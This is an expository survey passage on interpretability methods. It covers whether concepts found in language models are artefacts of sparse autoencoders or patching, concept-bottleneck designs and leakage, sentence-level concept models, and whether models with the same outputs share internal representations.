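Random directions are nearly perpendicular to most others in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a feature could turn until its similarity with a useful direction was about 0.6. Good results from this version therefore don't mean that random directions are as good as learned ones, and the versions with fully fixed parts are a stricter comparison.

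Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they chose themselves, so they could check how many of the true features each autoencoder recovered. The activations had 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four leading designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common.

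When all the features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none. The features could therefore be found, and failure depended on the design. The bias towards common features is a serious problem in looking for concepts, because a rare concept can still matter a great deal when it comes up. Size can mislead in the same way. In the Claude experiments, the J-space part of a concept's vector was small but produced most of the vector's effect.

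Even fully trained sparse autoencoders may learn different features from the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found this in autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues suggest a possible reason. They observed that training soon stops improving the reconstruction much, while many feature directions are still close to where they started. If features stay near their starting values, different starting values should lead to different features.

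Two autoencoders can learn different features from the same activity without either set being false. One might have a single feature for spiders, while the other has separate features for spiders as animals and spiders in stories, and both could be reasonable ways to divide the activity. But a researcher who claims that the model itself has a spider feature, rather than that one autoencoder happened to learn one, should show that the feature reappears when autoencoders are trained with other seeds. Even that isn't conclusive, because autoencoders with the same bias towards common features will tend to find and miss the same ones.

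A result is therefore more convincing when methods that work differently agree on it. The best example so far is the separation of meaning from language, which patching and transcoder edits both support. The two methods have different weaknesses, so the same artefact is unlikely to explain both results.

A check is useful only if a bad method can fail it. Specht and colleagues compared four ways of measuring how similar a model's layers are, and checked whether each layer came out most similar to one of its neighbours. All four methods passed, with average scores of at least 0.978 out of 1. Yet across most of the layers in Qwen3 8B, one method hid detailed structure that two of the others showed, so passing the check was little evidence that a method could detect that structure.

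### Several explanations for one behaviour

A single network can also match more than one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed this, and also that one algorithm can match different parts of the same network, as Sutter and colleagues report. The two-neuron network, for example, matches both the XOR algorithm and an algorithm that just copies $a$, and 100% of the swaps are correct for each.

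Two matching algorithms can both be true of the same network. An algorithm that computes $B_1$ and then gets the answer in one step leaves out $B_2$, which the more detailed algorithm includes, just as "she drove to work" leaves out the route given in "she drove to work along the river". Two algorithms conflict only if they are incompatible descriptions of what the network does, as the copying and XOR algorithms are.

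In that case, it helps to make a change that neither algorithm's map was designed for, such as setting the second neuron to 0 while the network is processing $(1, 1)$. Under the copying algorithm, this changes one bit that doesn't matter, so the output should stay at 1. The XOR algorithm gives the same prediction only if the change to one neuron is treated as two coordinated changes, with $b$ going from 1 to 0 and $v$ from 0 to 1. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar circuit for the two-pair task, in which setting one of the algorithm's variables requires rewiring another unit. A description that repeatedly needs such adjustments probably doesn't follow the network's own divisions, though this is a judgement about simplicity, not a proof.

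### Patches that create a new route

Linear interventions can mislead too. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues described an illusion in which changing a direction in a network's activations has the expected effect, but only because the change activates a parallel pathway that the network wasn't using for that purpose.

Another made-up pair of neurons shows how this can happen. The first neuron is $1$ for a friendly message and $-1$ for a hostile one, but no later part of the network reads it. The second neuron is always 0 on ordinary inputs, although later parts would respond to it if it changed. The activation is therefore $(1, 0)$ for a friendly message and $(-1, 0)$ for a hostile one. An experimenter patches only the amount along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$, from the friendly run into the hostile one. The friendly activation is

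$$(1, 0) = \tfrac12(1, 1) + \tfrac12(1, -1),$$

and the hostile one is the same with both signs reversed. Keeping the hostile amount of $(1, -1)$ and using the friendly amount of $(1, 1)$ gives

$$\tfrac12(1, 1) - \tfrac12(1, -1) = (0, 1).$$

The second neuron is now 1, and the output can change. The opposite patch sets that neuron to $-1$. Patching has turned information that the network did not use into a signal on a normally inactive neuron, so the experimenter may wrongly conclude that they have found the direction that controls friendliness.

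Two controls can expose the problem. The first is to patch the whole activation from the friendly run. Here that gives $(1, 0)$, which leaves the second neuron at 0 and has no effect. If patching one direction works but patching the entire activation doesn't, the direction probably isn't what the network normally uses. The second is to check whether the patched activation resembles any that occur naturally. Here $(0, 1)$ never occurs naturally. The same concern applies to steering at several times a feature's normal strength, as in the experiment that replaced antonym features with synonym features.

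Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating an intervention, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. This is a fair point if the aim is only to control the model, since the patch does change the output. It is a much weaker defence of the claim that the model already used the concept. For independent control, researchers need to show that they have changed the concept the network uses, and an effect through a route it doesn't normally use doesn't show this.

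### What a convincing claim should report

The evidence for a located concept should include:

- the kinds of map or direction the researchers allowed, how they chose among them, and how well a simpler one worked
- results from the same procedure on an untrained network, and from random directions or a partly random autoencoder
- results of interventions on held-out inputs that differ in a relevant way, such as new names, wording or languages
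- the effect of patching the whole activation, and whether the changed activations stay within the model's normal range
- how often the finding recurs with different random seeds, and which rival explanations fit equally well
- whether a method with different weaknesses finds the same concept

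## Can a concept layer be built into a model?

When researchers search a trained network for concepts, their search method may introduce the concepts they find. They can instead choose the concepts first and design a network that has to compute them before producing its output. The design specifies which unit should represent each concept, but researchers still have to check that the unit carries that concept and nothing else.

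### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues set out the standard design, the *concept bottleneck model*, in 2020. One part of the network predicts a list of concepts $c$ from the input $x$, and a second part predicts the answer $y$ from those concepts:

$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y.$$

A widely used set of bird photographs has labels for 112 visible traits and 200 species. A bottleneck model first estimates the traits, then names the species from them. If a birdwatcher sees that the model got the wing colour wrong, she can correct that value, and the second part of the model will name the species again using the correction.

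The two parts can learn separately, with the second part using the true concept labels, or together. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write the joint objective as

$$\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{concepts}} + \mathcal L_{\text{answer}}.$$

With a small $\lambda$, training rewards right answers much more than accurate concepts.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to text. The researchers had ChatGPT list concepts relevant to each class of text, such as positive reviews. A separate model scored how closely each text matched each concept, and the units in the bottleneck learned to reproduce those scores. On a set of short reviews, the classifier was right 90.1% of the time, compared with 94.6% for an ordinary model. After the researchers corrected the concept scores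 and retrained the classifier, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

However, the correction used each text's correct class label, setting a concept's score to zero whenever the text belonged to a different class from the concept. A negative review that praised the acting would therefore get a zero for GOOD ACTING, and the unit for that concept would partly learn whether the review was positive. The recovered accuracy therefore doesn't show that the named concepts contain enough information for the task.

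### A module with 33,000 concepts

Sun and colleagues also built a version that generates text. The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Steerling is a diffusion model for text that learns to fill in hidden tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order.

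The researchers first had a language model tag 44 million passages, then merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, covering tone as well as subject matter. In a blind test, people saw words typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted them. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. So the names suit the text they came from, but the test didn't measure what the units inside Steerling respond to.

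The concept module sits between the last layer and the unembedding matrix. It splits the final vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{known}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unknown}} + \varepsilon.$$

Each known concept has a learned direction $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. There are three times as many unknown concepts, which work the same way but have no labels, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. If $w_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $y$, the token's score splits in the same way:

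$$s_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot w_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot w_y) + \varepsilon \cdot w_y.$$

In a made-up model with two dimensions, let $h = (2.2, 1.5)$ and let the row for "8" be $(1, 2)$:

| Part | Vector | Contribution to the score for "8" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "spiders", 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 |
| Known concept "numbers", 0.5 × (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 2.0 |
| Unknown concept, 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 |
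| Residual | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| Total | (2.2, 1.5) | 5.2 |

This split is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasise, but it would be just as exact with random concept directions, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. That definition also means that recalculating the residual would cancel any edit to an activation in the module, so anyone making an edit has to hold the residual fixed. Whether the model uses the concepts depends on training, so the researchers randomly removed the residual during training to keep the model from relying on it. They also tried leaving it out altogether, but this weakened the model's abilities enough that they kept it.

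The concepts' share of a score is the total size of their contributions divided by the total size of all contributions. In the example, the known and unknown concepts supply 4.7 of 5.2 points, or 0.90. Steerling's average was 0.876 after its second stage of training. That includes the unknown concepts, so the share from known concepts alone must be smaller. The measure also ignores whether a contribution raises or lowers the score. If the known concepts added 5 points, the unknown ones subtracted 5 and the residual added 1, the share would be $10/11 \approx 0.91$, even though the net score came entirely from the residual.

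A more basic limit is that $K_i \cdot w_y$ is the same in every text. In the example, the "spiders" concept adds 2 points to "8" for each unit of activation, whether the text is a ghost story or a question about legs. So the module can't combine SPIDER with a question about legs to get "8". The layers below it have to do that, and nothing requires them to use the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to have explained the whole network. But each concept in the module is by design a fixed tendency towards certain tokens, so the module can't provide evidence for a difference in kind.

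Building in concepts didn't immediately provide independent control either, because the model still had to learn to respond to changes in them. When the researchers steered the model after the main stage of training, by adding a concept's direction to its earlier layers, roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strong the push. They link this problem to less frequent concepts. A language model scored the output for the presence of the concept and the quality of the writing, each out of 2. Steering got a combined score of 1.020, while naming and describing the concept in the prompt got 1.156. Further training, which included practice at responding to steering, raised the steering score to 1.148.

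### What the module costs

Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of small language model with and without the module, at four levels of computing power each, to measure how much the module reduces performance. They conclude that it has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with scale, and that the reduction doesn't grow.

The paper acknowledges that the list of concepts stayed the same size as the models grew, which complicates the comparison. The module made up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling. This handicaps the smallest concept models and makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it probably is. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72, but this doesn't show how well the same model would have done without the module.

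The benchmark results don't show this either, because they compare Steerling with models from other groups, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and different data. Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, and six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. The gap was larger after instruction training, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests and five open models averaged 45.4%. LLaDA 8B, which is also a diffusion model, scored 61.8% and 54.7% on the two sets. The difference in computing power surely explains part of these gaps, but the figures don't show how much comes from the module.

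### Predicting sentences instead of tokens

Meta's Large Concept Model (2024) separates meaning from wording more completely. Its "concepts" are whole sentences. As *The Future of AI* (2025) describes it, an encoder turns each sentence into a fixed-size vector, a central model works on these vectors, and a decoder turns the results back into text or speech. The central model predicts the next sentence's vector without choosing any words. Of the designs here, this is the closest to Levelt's account of human speech, in which a speaker forms a message before putting it into words.

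The vectors come from *SONAR* (2023), a system designed to represent a sentence the same way in any language, whether written or spoken. The encoder covers more than 200 written languages, and the decoder can turn the same vector into a sentence in any language it supports. If SONAR works as designed, the model has invariance and half of independent control, since the decoder's language can be changed without changing the vector.

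How well it works depends on the language. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), which presents a successor, reports how often each system fails to match a sentence with its English translation. The original failed for 5.1% of sentences in Afrikaans, 6.8% in Standard Arabic and 49.5% in Nigerian Fulfulde. The successor failed for 1.2%, 2.4% and 27.6%. A model that reasons over the original vectors would therefore often start from the wrong meaning in Fulfulde.

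Predicting a vector is also difficult when a text could continue in several ways. Suppose a story could continue equally well with a sentence at $(1, 0)$ or one at $(-1, 0)$. A model that minimises the average squared error will predict $(0, 0)$, halfway between them, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. A language model that predicts tokens avoids this problem because it can give both continuations a probability and then pick one. Meta also tried a diffusion method, which can produce one of the possible vectors but takes many steps.

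*SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise in which the model also predicts sentence vectors, but training passes each one through the fixed decoder and measures how probable it makes the tokens of the real next sentence. The paper reports competitive text quality from models with 39 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. However, this method brings wording back into training, because it scores each vector by the words it leads to.

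A sentence vector may carry wording as well as meaning. One test would be to encode "The dog is big" and "The dog is large" and see whether the decoder reliably returns the original adjective. If it did, the vector would contain more than the meaning the two sentences share.

### Leakage

Researchers call it *leakage* when a unit carries information that its label doesn't mention. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts a doctor can read off a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list of concepts. Training can make the model encode that information in the exact value of the tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes what the model has recorded about the spread.

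Accurate concepts don't rule this out. Suppose the answer $y$ is 1 if either of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. Let the unit for the first concept take these values:

| First concept | Second concept | Answer | Value of the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 0.1 |
| absent | present | 1 | 0.4 |
| present | either | 1 | 0.9 |

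With a cut-off of 0.5, the unit identifies the first concept perfectly. But the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 also gives away the answer. Parisini and colleagues measure this as

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is how much of it the unit's value $\hat c_i$ or the true concept $c_i$ removes. Here the true concept removes about 38% of the uncertainty and the unit removes all of it, so the score is 0.62. A second score, ICL, measures how much more the units reveal about one another than the true concepts do.

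In one experiment, two models trained on pictures of simple shapes both got every concept and every answer right. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should not have reduced accuracy. One model was unaffected, but the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than if its second part had been trained on true concepts. It had evidently been relying on the exact values of its predicted concepts. Putting more weight on the concepts during training reduced this leakage but didn't eliminate it.

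*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, using concepts found automatically and a single training run of each:

| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These averages are low, but a low score isn't always good. The last design scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. The estimates also depend on the method. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affected the stability of their own measure.

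Steerling's residual also lets information bypass the named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as a direct route for leakage, but notes that removing them can make a model much worse at its task. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts some extra information about the answer when the list of concepts is incomplete, as long as that information is well controlled. This seems reasonable for a language model, since no list covers everything people write about, but an explanation that uses only the named concepts is then incomplete too.

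None of the four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues track would reliably detect leakage within a known concept. In their example, a unit labelled "sports" also encodes gender, but it could still detect sports accurately and promote words about sport. They reduced the risk of leakage early in training by often replacing the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones. They phased this out, so by the end of training, encoding extra information in the exact activations could again improve the model's performance.

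Stricter designs can prevent this. Parisini and colleagues' "hard" bottlenecks round every concept to 0 or 1 and train the second part on the true labels, which leaves no exact values that could carry extra information. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace the concept layer with a written caption in *Caption Bottleneck Models* and train a classifier only on that text, a design they call leakage-free by construction. But because the intermediate stage is itself text, it can't show that a model represents meaning separately from words.

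### What a built-in layer proves

Hard bottlenecks and the Large Concept Model show that a network can have a separate concept stage and still be useful. How much performance it loses depends on how strictly the design enforces that stage. Steerling performs fairly close to ordinary models, partly because its residual carries information that the concepts miss.

Even without leakage, a unit in a built-in concept layer may not detect the concept it is labeled with. Like a truth probe, it can learn something that usually accompanies the concept. If every duck in the training photographs is swimming, for example, a unit labeled "webbed feet" may detect water instead. Built-in concepts therefore need the same tests on unfamiliar inputs as concepts that researchers find after training.

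These designs also don't show that ordinary language models have a concept stage, because ordinary training doesn't require one. Researchers could compare the two kinds of model by freezing an ordinary one, fitting Steerling's concept module to its final activations, and measuring how much the known concepts contribute. If they contributed much less than in Steerling, training with the module built in would have changed how the model represents things. If they contributed about as much, the ordinary model might already be organised that way, or the measure might be too easy to satisfy. Repeating the test on an untrained network would help distinguish between those last two explanations.

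## Can two models give the same outputs and represent things differently?

A single network can match two incompatible algorithms, as the copying and XOR example showed. Conversely, two networks can give the same output for every input while their hidden layers differ. The hidden layers may differ only in their coordinates, or the networks may compute their answers in different ways.

### Rotating a hidden layer

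Take a made-up network with two hidden units and no nonlinear steps. On a sentence about spiders, its hidden vector is $h = (5, 0)$, and its output is the dot product of $h$ with the weights $w = (1, 2)$, which is 5. Now rotate the hidden layer with

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden vector becomes $Qh = (3, 4)$. With the old weights the output would be 11, but rotating the weights as well gives $Qw = (-1, 2)$ and an output of $-3 + 8 = 5$. The same thing works for every input. If $W_1$ computes the hidden layer and $W_2$ reads it, then for any invertible matrix $Q$,

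$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1.$$

A researcher who labels single units would describe the two networks differently, because one unit responds to the spider sentence in the first network and two do in the second. If they looked for directions instead, they would find $(1, 0)$ in the first and $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the second. Removing either direction has the same effect on the output, because the rotation changes only the coordinates.

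Most rotations of a layer's units would change the network's outputs if a ReLU step follows, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. But swapping two units along with their weights, or doubling one unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, doesn't change any output.

### A table and a procedure

Some differences remain after any change of coordinates. Suppose one program adds numbers digit by digit, carrying a 1 when needed, and another looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The two programs give the same output for every pair in the table.

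An experimenter can tell the two programs apart by changing something inside them. For 47 + 38, the first program adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1. Setting the carry to 0 lowers the answer from 85 to 75, and the same change lowers 4,500 of the 10,000 sums by 10. The table has no carry to change. An experimenter can change its entry for 47 + 38, but that affects no other sum.

### A machine that stores every conversation

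Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used an enormous table to attack the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly. People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team recording on tape all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

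This machine could talk sensibly for an hour, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit goes to the programmer who thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One possible sign is that the machine doesn't know recent news, because the team made its tapes in advance. Block answers that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either.

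A different reply is that nobody could build the machine. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, estimates that speech carries about 16.7 bits of information per second. A conversation of $t$ seconds can then go in roughly $2^{16.7t}$ ways, so a machine with $N$ bits of storage can last at most

$$t = \frac{\log_2 N}{16.7} \text{ seconds}.$$

A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (an extremely small unit of space), could cover conversations of up to 36.6 seconds. Each further second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Signals also have to cross the store in time for a reply, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre could cover 5.6 seconds.

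This doesn't refute Block if his claim is about what intelligence means, because an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. But a real system that talks sensibly for several minutes, whatever the other person says, can't be storing every possible conversation. It must produce its replies from something more compact, though that could still be a large, untidy collection of partial rules.

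### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give almost exactly the same outputs. Each network draws a single image by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. The finished image therefore shows the network's output for every input it can receive, and the researchers could turn each hidden unit's activity into an image too.

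The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing favourites from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm varied the networks' weights and structure, and the visitors had no fixed target. One lineage produced an image of a skull. The researchers rewrote that network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layers with random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, to reproduce the skull.

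In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's units look like a disordered patchwork, with no symmetry until the output layer. The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights altered the height of the mouth or made one eye wink, and the picture usually remained a skull. They report that changing any weight in the trained network distorted the picture in a meaningless way.

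Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation *fractured*, because the network encodes one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because features that should be independent affect one another. Fracture is close to a failure of invariance, and entanglement to a failure of independent control. So we can't infer invariance or independent control from a network's outputs, even if we have seen all of them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can match in everything an observer sees and still differ when someone intervenes.

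The trained network is unlikely to be just the evolved one in rotated coordinates. To check, the researchers looked at the trained network's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, and changed its weights along random directions. It still looked disordered, while the evolved network kept varying in meaningful ways. However, principal components are only one alternative set of axes.

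It is unclear how much a skull image can show about language models. The detailed comparison covers only three images, and the skull network was trained on a single skull, so training put little pressure on it to encode symmetry once and use it twice. The same concept appears in a vast number of contexts in a language model's training, which might favor a single shared representation. Kumar and colleagues accept this possibility and propose training networks on two, four or eight skulls to see whether the disorder disappears. They also don't claim that gradient descent must produce disorder. In earlier work, the same kind of evolutionary algorithm also produced bloated networks when it was given a fixed target image, so the open-ended search may matter more than the algorithm.

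Evidence from language models' answers is more indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 got both right, but it might have one adding mechanism for all objects or just enough separate ones to cover the common cases. Studies of models' internals are more helpful. They found that Claude adds 36 and 59 partly by combining rough sizes, and that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello relied on many narrow rules, including one that applied only after a move to square A4. Competent models can evidently work this way, but a few cases don't show how common it is.

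### What training favours

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much a hidden layer can vary in the simplest case, a linear network that computes $W_2W_1x$. They described every pair of weight matrices that does a task equally well. In one example, the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They could choose weights that arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the right answers.

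A common way to compare networks is to measure how similar each network's hidden vectors are for each pair of inputs. If these vectors are the columns of $H$, the similarities are the entries of $H^\top H$. A rotation $Q$ leaves them unchanged because $(QH)^\top(QH) = H^\top H$, but other invertible matrices can stretch the space and change them. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the next weights ignore it or cancel it out.

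Accuracy on new data doesn't remove this freedom, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 1 using two weights. It could use $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, or $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. If small independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$ affect both weights, then for an input of 1 the output has an error variance of approximately

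$$\sigma^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2),$$

which is $2\sigma^2$ for the first pair and about $100\sigma^2$ for the second. In Braun and colleagues' networks, minimising this kind of error fixes the similarities between inputs, so the elephant is no longer an option. Only rotations and reflections remain.

Braun and colleagues also rearranged the hidden activations of a ReLU network that recognises handwritten digits. They made the activations look like two elephants without changing the predicted label for any training image, although the exact probabilities changed. Other changes preserved the outputs exactly but altered how similar the hidden activations were for different images. Most of these changes made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights. Training that favours small weights may therefore steer networks towards similar representations, but Braun and colleagues regard this as a bias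 of some training methods rather than a general law.

### When the outputs fix the last layer

For the last layer of a language model, stronger conclusions are possible. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study the same kind of model as Park and colleagues, written here as

$$p(y \mid x) \propto e^{f(x) \cdot g(y)},$$

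with $f(x)$ for the final vector and $g(y)$ for the unembedding row. Choose any token $y_0$ as a reference point. The log odds of another token are then

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big).$$

Now take $M$ tokens, where $M$ is the number of dimensions, and put the differences $g(y) - g(y_0)$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $L$. A second model has its own final vectors $f'$ and matrix $L'$. If the two models give every token the same probability in every context, their log odds are equal, so

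$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x), \qquad f(x) = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top f'(x).$$

One fixed matrix therefore turns every final vector of the second model into the corresponding vector of the first. The step with the inverse assumes a *diversity condition*, that the models' vectors don't all fit into a space with fewer dimensions. GPT-2 should meet this condition easily because it has far more tokens (about 50,000) than dimensions.

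If a linear probe can read a property from one model's final vectors, then an equally good probe exists for the other model. But the equations also show that the final vector contains no information beyond the log odds, so anything it encodes must affect the probability of some token, even if the model never outputs that token.

The theorem covers only the last layer. Two models could have identical final vectors even if one used SPIDER as an intermediate step to produce "8" and the other produced it directly. Nielsen and colleagues describe the equivalent question for earlier layers as an open problem.

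Real models also never have exactly equal probabilities, and being close isn't always enough. Suppose two image classifiers are almost certain that a picture shows a cat. The first gives "dog" a probability of $10^{-6}$ and "spaceship" $10^{-12}$, and the second gives them the other way round. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)},$$

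which here is only about 0.000014, because it gives unlikely labels hardly any weight. Yet the log odds of "dog" against "cat" are about −14 in one model and −28 in the other. If such differences vary irregularly from picture to picture, no linear map will relate the final vectors.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can represent things differently even when the divergence between their outputs is arbitrarily small. In one series of constructed models, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the similarity of their representations, scored from 0 to 1, never rose above 0.001. They also trained image classifiers twice and found a pair with nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a similarity of only 0.55. The first classifier represented trucks between cars and ships, and the second represented them between cars and horses. This pair is weaker evidence than the theorem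 because the divergence between its outputs was about 1.1, so the two classifiers didn't give nearly the same answers.

They propose another distance between distributions that takes the log probabilities of unlikely labels into account. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, a measure of the difference between the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. This bound is only useful below 1, so a model with 4,096 dimensions would need $\epsilon$ below about 0.00012. Larger networks may do better than the bound in practice. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were more similar to one another in both their representations and their outputs, as measured by this distance.

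### From last layer to concepts

A linear map between two models' final vectors doesn't reveal what those vectors represent. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to answer that by making assumptions about where text comes from. They suppose that a list of hidden variables $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_\ell)$, such as topic, tense and sentiment, produces both the context and the next token:

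$$p(x, y) = \sum_z p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)\,p(z).$$

If three conditions hold, a model trained to predict the next token will have final vectors of approximately the form

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1 \mid x);\; \ldots;\; \log p(z_\ell \mid x)\big] + b.$$

Each vector would be a mixture of log probabilities, one for every value of every concept, if the tokens were diverse enough and the context almost completely determined every concept. The second condition is doubtful for a sentence such as "She waited by the bank".

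The third condition, that different next tokens point to almost the same combination of concepts, looks hardest to meet. If gender is one of the concepts, "king" makes male nearly certain and "queen" makes female nearly certain, so the two distributions over concepts differ about as much as distributions can. Liu and colleagues defend the condition by noting that each token bears on only a few concepts, but a large change in a single concept is enough to break it.

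Even if the formula holds, recovering the concepts means finding both $A$ and the log probabilities from their product, and many different pairs give the same product. Superposition would make this harder still, so Liu and colleagues assume that only a few concepts are active at once, an assumption also used in sparse autoencoders. They tested 12 versions of their method on Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models and report advantages over sparse autoencoders, including in a test on 113 datasets.

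Good results would make the method useful, but they wouldn't show that text really comes from variables like these. The theorem also doesn't establish that concepts and outputs differ in kind, because the same final vector can be described as either a set of beliefs about concepts or a set of log odds for tokens.

### Do separately trained models converge?

Models with similar outputs don't have to share representations, but training might still lead them to similar ones. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the claim that as networks grow, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even across text and images.

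To compare a language model with an image model, researchers can give one a set of captions and the other the matching pictures. For each item $i$, they list its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, $N_i$ and $N'_i$, and calculate the average overlap across $n$ items:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_i \cap N'_i|}{k}.$$

If both models place a picture of a cat and its caption near the same other items, the overlap is high. Rotating either model's activations doesn't change the overlap. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

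Some of the apparent trend came from how similarity was measured. Larger models can get higher scores by chance, and researchers often compare many layers and report the best match, which also raises scores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (Gröger et al., 2026) estimated the chance level by shuffling the data. After this correction, larger models still agreed more on which items were neighbours, but measures of overall similarity, which also depend on how far apart items are, mostly stopped increasing with model size.

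That correction is now disputed too. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting the best score across layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity, so they consider global convergence an open question. Both sides accept the agreement on neighbours.

Shared neighbours also don't show that two models share concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that without a criterion for what an activation represents, researchers may mistake spurious correlation for real representation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more similar to each other than trained ones were, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a measure of overall similarity. It attributes the similarity of trained models to shared architecture and data rather than a common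 model of the world. The figures don't quite establish that, because training could replace one kind of similarity with another. They do show that this measure needs an untrained network for comparison, as the scores for autoencoder features did. The study also found that the models converged mainly in how they processed inputs, and most strongly on problems where they reasoned badly.

Another way to test for convergence is to fit a map from one model's vectors to another's. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* warns that success can mean very little if the map is linear and the sample is small. For example, with 1,000 sentences and 4,096 dimensions, a linear map can usually match the sentences perfectly even if the two models have nothing in common. The map therefore has to work on sentences that were not used to fit it.

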